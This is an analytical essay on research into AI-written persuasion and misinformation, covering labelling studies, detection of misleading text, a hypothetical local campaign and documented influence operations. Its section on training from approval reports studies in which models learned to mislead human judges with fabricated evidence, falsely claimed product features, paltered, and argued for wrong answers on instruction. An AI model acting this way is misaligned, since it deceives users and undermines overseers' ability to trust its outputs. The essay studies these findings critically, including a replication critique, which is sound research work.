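Labeling policy arguments as AI-generated has so far made little or no difference to readers' opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income that looked like a page from BBC News. One version argued for the policy in about 200 words, and another gave both sides. Half of the participants saw a note at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. They rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning more, but their support for the policy was practically the same (a difference of 0.02 points, p = .62).

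This is good evidence on accuracy ratings, because the sample was drawn at random from British addresses. It tells us less about persuasion, because everyone read an article, and the article may not have persuaded anybody. The label also came after the text, when readers had already taken in the argument. It lowered accuracy ratings less when the researchers had first told readers about generative AI, which suggests that some of the distrust comes from unfamiliarity.

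The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues avoids the first problem, since its short messages moved support by almost 10 points on average. For a law that requires labels, the relevant comparison is between a message with an AI label and one with no label. The labelled message moved support by 0.11 points more, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so a label could have removed at most about 18% of the average effect. Older people were a partial exception, as they were about three points less persuaded by messages labelled as coming from an AI than by those labelled as coming from a human expert.

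Experiments have produced mixed results on whether AI labels reduce trust in factual text. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant loss, but *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which readers trusted news articles less when the articles carried an AI label, even though they judged them accurate and fair. Even if labels do reduce trust, a loss of this size doesn't seem to make an argument much less persuasive.

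Authorship labels probably matter more for personal testimony than for arguments, because a mother's account of her son's illness is evidence only if the mother exists. To test this, researchers could put the same label on an argument and on a first-person story about the same policy, then measure support for the policy after each.

A more detailed label may have a larger effect. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a model that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Their results come from short conversations, not articles.

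| What people saw | Change in support, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the model's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

An equivalence test ruled out any effect of the simple notice larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This is unsurprising, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a machine. But that can't be the whole explanation, because labelling also made no detectable difference in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where it wasn't obvious who or what had written the messages.

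The fuller notice halved the effect. People who saw it raised more objections, found the conversation more manipulative and were more willing to penalise the campaign behind it. The notice revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and the instruction to hide that aim, so the experiment can't show which of these made people wary. Most people would be wary if told that a chatbot had orders to hide its purpose.

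Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. This corresponds to the notice that had no effect. An article could carry the fuller kind, such as a line saying that opponents of the Eastbrook lease had instructed a model to turn residents against it. This notice might work less well than in a chat, because people already expect a campaign's article to take sides. It would also depend on the campaign's honesty about its instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

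## Can readers or software tell when a text misleads?

A resident who knows that a language model wrote the Eastbrook article still can't tell whether to believe it, since both models and people can write accurate or false articles. To find out whether a text misleads, a researcher has to know the truth about its subject and compare it with what readers believe afterwards. The questions she needs to ask them depend on how the text misleads.

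| How the text misleads | Example from Eastbrook | What the measurement needs |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | The article reports lead in thirty of the forty homes, when inspectors found it in three | A known answer, and a question about the number of homes |
| An invented source | The article quotes a report by university engineers that doesn't exist | A search for the report, and a second group that reads the same claim without it |
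| True facts that imply something false | Bills in Millford rose by 30% after its lease, and the article omits the 32% rise in towns without one | A known answer on what the lease did to bills, and a question about that |
| Fiction with a false claim about the world | Children in a novel die within a week of drinking water with Eastbrook's level of lead | Questions about real lead poisoning, and a second group that reads the novel without that detail |

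To find out whether the Millford article misled readers, the researcher has to ask them whether the lease caused the increase. A question about the size of the increase would show only that they had learned something true. She also can't count every change of mind as an error. No one knows whether Eastbrook should lease its waterworks, so a reader who turns against the idea may or may not have been misled.

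### Scoring belief in true and false claims

A reader who believes nothing will never believe a falsehood. Researchers therefore ask about true claims as well, and calculate

truth discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Suppose three groups of residents read an article with five true claims and five false ones, then rate each claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

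| What residents saw | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article alone | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| The article and a warning that it may contain errors | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| The article and the inspectors' figures | 72 | 30 | 42 |

The warning reduced belief in both the false claims and the true ones by 15 points. Only the inspectors' figures helped residents tell the true claims from the false ones.

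The same score can measure an article's effect on its readers. If people who read nothing have a discernment of 25 on these ten claims, the article alone has made residents slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, even though they now believe more true claims.

### Readers of true and fake news

Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, had 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries rate 20 articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Ten came from reputable South African news outlets. The other ten were GPT-4o's versions of the same articles with false information added. In the pair that the researchers print, the true article has about 120 words and reports a police commissioner's allegations against senior officials. The fake has about 165 words and adds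 unnamed government insiders who attribute the allegations to a personal grudge.

The researchers report how far each group's ratings were from the ideal answers, and these distances convert back into average ratings.

| Readers | True articles | Fake articles | Discernment | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 | −0.08 | 3.45 |
| Others | 2.92 | 3.19 | −0.27 | 3.05 |

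The South Africans in Schlippe and colleagues' study trusted all the articles more than the other group did, as the researchers suggest. This is why the researchers could describe them as better at recognising true news and worse at recognising fake news. Neither group could tell true from fake, and both rated the fakes slightly higher. The groups' discernment differed by only 0.19 points, which could easily be chance with 89 people and ten pairs of articles.

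Participants also ticked their reasons for each judgment. South Africans cited their own knowledge of the topic as often when they were wrong as when they were right (15.5%). People from other countries relied more on the quality of the writing, and cited it somewhat more often when they were wrong (26.9%) than when they were right (22.1%). They did better when they considered whether the story made sense, a reason they gave for 20.0% of correct judgments and 11.7% of incorrect ones.

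Every fake in this study was machine-written and every true article came from a news outlet, so a reader who was good at spotting machine prose would also have seemed good at spotting falsehoods. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) avoid this confusion in *Can Humans Tell?* by asking about source and truth separately. Their participants read news fragments written by six models and by people, then rated each on one slider from "machine" to "human" and another from "fake" to "legitimate". Source ratings for machine and human text did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that people can't reliably tell the two apart.

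The weakness is that about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing. Machine-written texts received source ratings near the middle of the scale, but this is hard to interpret without a good estimate for human texts. Readers could distinguish the two to some extent if human texts averaged 65 out of 100, for example, but not if they also averaged 50.

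With so few human texts, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was at least 0.42 standard deviations, which corresponds to being right about 58% of the time in a balanced test. The result is decent evidence that these readers weren't good at recognising machine-written news, but they may have been a little better than chance. The result also depends heavily on which few human texts the researchers chose. The totals they report are inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts would have produced more than 5,000 judgments.

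Loth and colleagues compare legitimacy ratings for human and machine texts but not for true and fake stories, so their results provide no score for discernment, the ability to tell true stories from fake ones. They do report that after about 30 texts people became less accurate and answered "fake" more often. Tired readers may believe fewer false stories only because they believe fewer stories overall.

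A stronger study would combine the two designs, with separate questions and equal numbers of true and false texts by people and by machines.

### Good and bad advice in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested deception with questions that had known answers. In their first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. The persuaders were secretly instructed to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it when quiz-takers chose the answer they had argued for. The chats were short, with Claude writing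 about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14.

| Persuader | Accuracy when steered towards the right answer | Accuracy when steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Claude's honest advice raised that score by 12.2 points, which is 41% of the 29.8 points missed by people working alone. Its dishonest advice lowered the score by 15.1 points, which is 22% of the 70.2 points scored alone. So people were harder to move away from a right answer than from a wrong one, presumably because some of them knew the right answer. Across both kinds of advice, people who chatted with Claude averaged 68.8%, no better than those who worked alone.

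A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% without advice, 83.6% with honest advice and 57.8% with dishonest advice.

Liu and colleagues examined whether Claude beat the human persuaders because it wrote more. Claude wrote about 620 more words than they did over the whole quiz, and people who received more words complied slightly more often. Analysed alone, length could account for about 6.5 percentage points of Claude's advantage, which is most of it, though this result narrowly missed significance on one of two tests. When the researchers analysed five features of the writing together, the estimate for length fell to 4.8 points and was no longer significant. Only words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", still contributed significantly, adding about 1.4 points.

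Persuaders weren't assigned to write more or to sound more certain, so the links between these traits and persuasiveness are only correlations. DeepSeek used words expressing certainty even more than Claude did but was less persuasive. These results don't show that adding words like "absolutely" would make an article more persuasive.

People became warier when Claude argued for wrong answers, with compliance falling by 1.58 percentage points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the last. When it argued for right answers, the decline was small and not significant, and compliance with human persuaders didn't fall. After staying at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, people complied 60.5% of the time on later questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This difference doesn't prove that recognizing Claude's errors made people suspicious,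 because people who know more may both have more such experiences and comply less, but the steady decline also suggests that it did.

A long article might lose its readers' trust if they recognise one false claim in it. A plumber who spots a false claim about pipes in an op-ed may doubt its other nineteen claims. A reader who knows nothing about pipes gets no such warning, and most of the articles that have changed beliefs in experiments were on obscure subjects.

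### Training on what people approve of

Checking an answer about a long text is harder because it takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words. At 240 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of the passage. The model, a version of Llama 2, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice.

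The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this standard method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The training hardly changed how often the answers were right, but readers accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%. With a different reward model, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model contradicted itself less, quoted the passage selectively and invented more convincing evidence. One reader cited fabricated statistics from the model as the reason for agreeing with it.

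This result was influential, but later work has made it much less certain that ordinary training causes the problem. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

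When Chandna and colleagues switched to the newer Llama 3.1, supplied the whole passage to both models and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but not the whole original result. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the test with human readers.

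The readers in 2024 did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows what can happen when a model learns from judges who can't check the facts. The Eastbrook campaign would create similar conditions if it kept the articles that test readers found most convincing and didn't give those readers the inspectors' report.

Two studies of somewhat later models, both using short texts, found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants to satisfy users. When Llama 3 had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, also became more common, and its estimated harm to buyers nearly doubled. After training, it was the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language they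 measured, ahead of unsupported claims.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of a simulated audience. The share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The researchers emphasise the relative increase of 189%, but the absolute increase was only about three posts in a hundred. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In both models' campaign statements, disinformation rose slightly, from 5–6% to 6–7%.

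These studies support the worry that rewarding models for winning approval can make them less accurate, as instructions to persuade with facts did in the conversation experiments. They don't show how large the problem is in the models people use now. The researchers trained only small models, with about eight billion parameters, and neither study had people check a current model's claims about a long text.

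### How software checks claims

A typical automated fact-checker splits a text into claims, searches for documents about each one and checks whether the documents support it. For the original Eastbrook article, it would look for the inspectors' results, the lease and Millford's water bills.

Errors build up from step to step. Suppose the software extracts 90% of the false claims in a text, finds the right document for 80% of those, and judges 90% of the remaining claims correctly. It will catch 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the false claims. Long texts also produce more false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 5% of true claims, an op-ed with twenty true claims has a 64% chance of receiving at least one wrong flag.

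Software can judge a claim well when the evidence is on the web. In the British persuasion experiments, a model checked chatbots' claims, and its judgments agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Local claims are harder to check, since the only record of Eastbrook's lead tests may be a paper file at the town hall. If a text cites an invented report by name, software can search for the report and find that it doesn't exist, but it can't look up the unnamed insiders in the South African fake.

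Many detectors classify a whole text as real news or misinformation without assessing its individual claims. The table shows results on English posts from Twitter and fact-checking websites, and Chinese posts from the social network Weibo. About half of the English posts were misinformation, so random guessing would be right about half the time on those.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
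| A small language model's verdict, without sources | 57.8% | 71.1% |
| A classifier trained on the wording of posts (BERT) | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| A system that checks posts against evidence (RAV) | 72.0% | 79.8% |
| The best system with a check for omissions, from 2025 | 76.5% | 86.0% |
| A newer omission check, from 2026 | 80.8% | 88.3% |

Today's leading models would probably do much better than the small model in the top row. The evidence-checking system gained little over a classifier that looked only at wording.

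### When every sentence is true

The Millford article would pass a claim-by-claim check, because readers supply its false conclusion themselves and the software has nothing to extract.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system designed to check posts for omissions. It collects news from the three days before a post appeared, picks the reports most similar to the post, and splits the post and reports into sentences. A language model then compares the post's sentences with those from the reports and describes what the post seems to leave out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". A neural network combines these descriptions with the sentences and an ordinary detector's signals to reach a verdict.

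Every article leaves out almost everything, so an omission doesn't by itself make a text misleading. Wang and colleagues had a model sort the omissions in a sample of 1,000 posts into eight types. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and opposing viewpoints, while real news more often simplified complex issues. The Millford article omits a comparison by leaving out the 32%.

The newer system comes from Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*. They have a language model write down the missing fact itself instead of a possible motive for omitting it. In one of their examples, a post describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other reports add that only two officers were on duty and that the crowd had tried to storm government buildings. Without the retrieved reports, the system's accuracy in English falls from 80.8% to 76.2%. (The 80.8% may be slightly too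 high, since the other scores that Li and colleagues report imply about 79%.)

The system may not be as accurate on a long article. The English texts in the test, which the researchers call articles, averaged about one and a half sentences. The system reads at most ten sentences of a text and only the start of each news report. It also searches only the previous week's news, where it would be unlikely to find four years of water bills from other towns.

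The accuracy figures also mix posts that contain false statements with posts that mislead only by omission, so they don't show how many of the second kind the systems catch. Wang and colleagues found that adding the omission check to the BERT classifier raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 75.3%. When they had a language model guess what a post might have left out, without seeing any news reports, accuracy still reached 74.3%. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require finding a fact that the writer had actually omitted.

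Research on other short formats suggests why omissions are hard to catch. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews with the full stories and finds that misleading omissions usually change the perspective or implication rather than the topic, so a preview can match its story closely and still give readers the wrong idea. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models can often infer how readers will probably interpret a message, but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads when that depends on omitted information or outside evidence.

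This suggests that, for long texts, software could first predict what a reader would conclude, such as "the lease raised Millford's bills", and then check that conclusion as if the article had stated it. The prediction might be wrong, so people would have to read the article and say what they concluded. People are more reliable at reporting their conclusions than at labelling the misleading technique. In Liang and colleagues' study, human raters barely agreed on whether a model's reply contained paltering or other misleading language, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

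Fiction would need the same approach. The detectors above were trained on news and social media posts, and their results don't show whether they could detect when a novel gives readers a false belief about lead.

Researchers could test such software properly by writing pairs of long articles in which every sentence is true. Both Millford articles would report the 30% rise in bills, but only one would add that bills rose 32% elsewhere. A different group would read each version and say whether the lease had raised bills. A good detector would flag the version that left its readers with the wrong answer and pass the other.

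## How large are the effects and the risks outside experiments?

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to read a text and asked for their opinions a few minutes later. The residents of Eastbrook are not paid to read the campaign's article. Before a misleading article can do harm, someone has to produce it, and residents have to come across it, read it, believe it, keep believing it and act on it. Survey experiments measure mainly belief. They don't test whether people would find and read the text unpaid, and most end before participants have time to forget it or act on it.

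### How a 20-point effect shrinks

Suppose Eastbrook has 20,000 adults and the campaign's article falsely claims that the lease would let the company cut off anyone who pays a bill late. Without the article, 24% of residents would believe this. Among readers, 44% do, and this rise of 20 percentage points is about the effect that Goldstein and colleagues found for GPT-3's propaganda. The 40% in the table is roughly how much of the effect remained after a month in one of the British conversation experiments, and the other shares are invented.

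| Step | Share who get this far | Residents left |
|---|---|---|
| Come across the article | 10% of adults | 2,000 |
| Read it | 25% of those | 500 |
| Believe the claim because of it | 20% of those | 100 |
| Still believe it a month later | 40% of those | 40 |
| Act on it | 5% of those | 2 |

The 20-point effect among readers averages out to half a percentage point across the whole town, and falls to 0.2 points after a month. A poll of 1,000 residents has a margin of error of nearly three points, so it would not detect the effect.

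The table also shows where extra effort would make a difference. Making the article a quarter more persuasive would raise the last figure from 2 people to 2.5. Putting the original article on the front page of the local paper, where 60% of adults might see it, would raise the figure to 12. Ten more articles would help only if they reached residents who hadn't seen the first, or if reading several had more effect than reading one.

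The effect on real readers may be smaller than this calculation assumes. People who open an article about a waterworks lease probably follow local politics more closely than their neighbours do, and in several experiments the people who knew least were the easiest to persuade. If the effect on these readers were 10 points, every later number would halve. On the other hand, readers may repeat the claim to friends who never saw the article, and the table doesn't count those friends.

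How many people must be persuaded before harm results also depends on what they are persuaded to do. Two extra votes rarely decide an election, but two residents who stop paying for safe tap water and drink from an untested well may fall ill, whatever happens to the lease.

### DC Weekly before and after a language model

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, examined the first step, production, in a real campaign. DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were invented. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, revealed that the site belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its articles almost word for word from other outlets, mostly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to rewrite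 articles. Because the switch was sudden, Wack and colleagues could compare the site before and after it, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers used that part because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

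Wack and colleagues think the language model helped raise output, but say they can't rule out other changes inside the operation. The operators may have automated other parts of their work at the same time, or had more money or staff. Copying an article is also quicker than having a model rewrite it, so it is unclear why using a model would raise output at all.

The site's subject matter changed too. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

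H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that concerns topic i. An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers describe as almost double, though it is closer to one and a half times. With natural logarithms, an article split 92% to 8% between two topics scores 0.28, and one split 83% to 17% scores 0.46.

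The increase in entropy is weaker evidence of broader coverage than it seems. The researchers averaged the entropy of individual articles, so the increase shows that articles mixed more topics on average. A newspaper that gave equal space to all 28 topics would still score 0 if each article covered only one.

A second analysis compared articles from June and October, scoring them from 0 to 1 on whether they matched a description. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for mentioning crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The Hamas attack on Israel in October explains some of these increases, but both remained sizeable after the researchers accounted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

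Wack and colleagues ran a preregistered survey of 880 American adults to test whether the rewritten articles still persuaded readers. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. The main paper gives no word counts. Articles from both periods clearly raised agreement with their main point. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Readers also found the website about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = .513). These numbers imply a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 0.05 in one direction and 0.02 in the other, so a large change in credibility is unlikely.

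The survey can't isolate the effect of the language model, because when the site adopted it, the site also switched to taking its stories largely from Fox News and Russian state media. If the new sources were more persuasive than the old ones, they could have hidden a loss caused by the rewriting. If they were less persuasive, the model may have improved them. Having the same model rewrite the older articles and testing those versions against the originals would isolate the model's effect. The model was also reworking stories that journalists or propagandists had already written, so its success doesn't show that it could have invented equally persuasive ones.

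The study also doesn't include figures for how many people read DC Weekly. Some of its false stories did spread widely. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. But the operators had written such stories carefully, and Wack and colleagues think the mass of ordinary news served mainly to make the site look genuine. If so, the machine-written articles may have helped a falsehood spread even if hardly anyone read them.

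### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The later steps are hard to study in a real campaign because propagandists don't give researchers data on their readers' opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, created their own campaign with a chatbot. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the chatbot for everyday tasks for four weeks before the experiment began.

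For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
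|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.069 standard deviations, and the interval for the percentage-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

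The tenfold gap arose partly because many users never encountered the covert argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's news digest and suggested economic topics to talk about. They were also paying people to have at least ten conversations a week, and had chosen basic income because it is relevant to many everyday subjects. Only 0.04% of conversations on the platform were about abortion, and 0.3% were about immigration.

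However, low exposure explains only a factor of about two in the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of meeting the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people the argument reached was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.51). This is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The remaining factor of five probably has several causes. The sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some covert conversations had taken place weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the topic in the final day, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. This hints that the effect faded, but these people may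 have differed from the rest in other ways.

The third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further, so repetition didn't seem to help. The covert group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it.

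An online article, like the covert chatbot, reaches only the people who come across it. In the Eastbrook example, only 2.5% of adults read the article, so limited reach reduces its effect by a factor of 40, compared with a factor of two in the chatbot experiment. But the article's subject doesn't have to be hidden and its case doesn't have to fit into 54 words, so its effect on its readers may be closer to that of the open conversation. The chatbot experiment is therefore good evidence that survey results should be reduced substantially to account for reach, but poor evidence of how an article affects its readers.

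It also doesn't test several features of articles. It had a single persuader, whereas a campaign can publish under many names. People may also respond differently to an article in a newspaper they trust or to one they chose for its headline. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue. They also note that their instruction was deliberately restrained, and that a company could train a chatbot to be more persuasive.

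In a field experiment on articles, a news app would show the op-ed to a random half of its users and then survey both halves, including people who never opened it. To detect a rise in belief from 24% to 24.5% with 80% power, the researchers would need about 115,000 people in each half, more than the total number of participants in the largest experiments on conversations.

### Stories that people ask for

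A person who asks a model for a story has already decided to give the story some attention. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied how often people make such requests in 573,453 English-language conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to OpenAI's models. A language model classified the chats, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

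About 34% of the conversations included a request for fiction, a category that covered original stories, role play, fan fiction and erotica. But 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share that included a request for fiction fell to 7.1%. Some of the heaviest users repeatedly asked for variations of the same story, sometimes for months.

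The users were not typical of the public. They found the chatbot on a website for machine-learning developers and could use it without an account, which may have attracted people who wanted sexual or otherwise restricted content. The models were also much weaker than today's, so the figures are a poor guide to how much machine-written fiction people request now. But the figures suggest that a small group may read far more of it than everyone else.

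Requested stories mostly spare a persuader the work of finding readers, but the readers choose the subject. Few people in Eastbrook will ask for a story about a waterworks lease. Many of the users also wrote long, detailed prompts, which leave the model less freedom over the plot, though it still supplies the background. Someone who requests hundreds of hospital dramas could pick up a false idea of how lead poisoning works without anyone intending it. Gupta and colleagues studied what people asked for, not what they believed afterwards, so their data can't show how often this happens.

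### What recent campaigns achieved

Since late 2025, investigators have described several campaigns that used language models to write or edit articles. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which bans the accounts involved and looks for their output online. It rates each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 3 means a campaign has spread over several platforms and shows some sign of reaching real audiences. Category 4 means it has reached the mainstream media.

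| Campaign | Articles | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| "No Bell", likely from Russia, aimed at Africa | Long commentary pieces | Published on a range of African news sites; one Facebook page had about 3,000 followers and three others almost none |
| "Trolling Stone", aimed at Argentina | News items of three or four paragraphs, and translated articles | Some published by regional news outlets; Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions |
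| International Burke Institute, from Russia | Mostly copied from real researchers; ChatGPT wrote posts promoting them | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels |
| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Almost 100 long articles, polished with ChatGPT | Published by small outlets around the world |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the first two campaigns and rates both at the low end of category 4. They earned that rating through the news sites and achieved very little on social media. OpenAI also observed that some machine-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. It concluded that an account's popularity mattered more than the use of AI.

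A propagandist can fill a website without a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles from the website of the Burke Institute, a supposed think tank, were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of category 3.

The Iranian campaign is the most relevant to long-form text. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the campaign published its articles under seven invented names. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), a small Florida newspaper ran a column about the war with Iran under one of these names. The website Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles under four of them. OpenAI found that, among the Iranian and Russian campaigns it had uncovered, those that placed stories in established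 outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

Publication does not always mean that an editor approved the text, though. Posts by one of the invented authors appeared on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can post without review. ChatGPT polished the Iranian articles, so it is unclear how much of the argument came from a person.

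An older Russian network, which the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop, shows that a large output can have little reach. It ran sites much like DC Weekly and in the spring of 2024 was publishing over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. That June, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found "little to no amplification" of the network's new machine-written content on social media.

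The network kept growing anyway, and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites that year. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. Recorded Future still considers the network's impact significant because influencers spread its most important stories, some of which have entered mainstream politics.

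Its biggest recent success was a fake video about a Senate candidate, not an article. Shortly before the American midterm elections, the video received about 857,000 views within 24 hours after accounts with large followings shared it, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The view count doesn't show how many people were persuaded, and many viewers may have scrolled past or already disliked the candidate. Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that it is "hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but that propaganda can reinforce what people already believe.

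These reports can mislead because they cover only campaigns that somebody caught. A more careful operation might have reached many more readers, or so few that nobody noticed it. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, and CopyCop now appears to run models on its own computers. Above all, followers, views and publications are evidence about the second step in the chain, and the investigators did not ask readers what they believed.

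### Cheap text or scarce attention?

People who take the risk most seriously tend to focus first on how much text AI can produce. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that political actors no longer need psychological profiles of voters, because they can shape attitudes by generating large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding text. DC Weekly fits the part of this argument about volume, since the site greatly increased its output without a detectable loss of persuasiveness.

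The volume of machine-generated text might also matter in a way that experiments with one article can't detect. An Eastbrook resident who reads five articles claiming that the company cuts off late payers, each under a different name, may reasonably take them as confirming one another, but a single campaigner with a language model can write all five. The chatbot experiment, where repetition added nothing, is only weak evidence against this, because repeated mentions by one chatbot don't look like independent confirmation.

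Fake authors may also damage trust in real ones. Mina treats the Iranian case as a challenge to trust in journalism, because AI makes it easier to imitate people and create credible identities. If residents learn that a columnist in the Eastbrook paper never existed, they may doubt even the paper's accurate report about lead in the water. Persuasion experiments would miss this harm because it doesn't require anyone to believe the fake columns, and it may grow when investigators expose them. The campaign investigations didn't measure it either, so its size is unknown.

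The sceptics focus on the second and third steps. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), an Oxford researcher accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. The researcher says it is harder to get someone's attention or to shift a view they already hold. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* adds that people are generally sceptical of political messages.

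Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The text itself costs next to nothing, but the estimate includes the price of reaching people, which limits the saving to between a quarter and a half.

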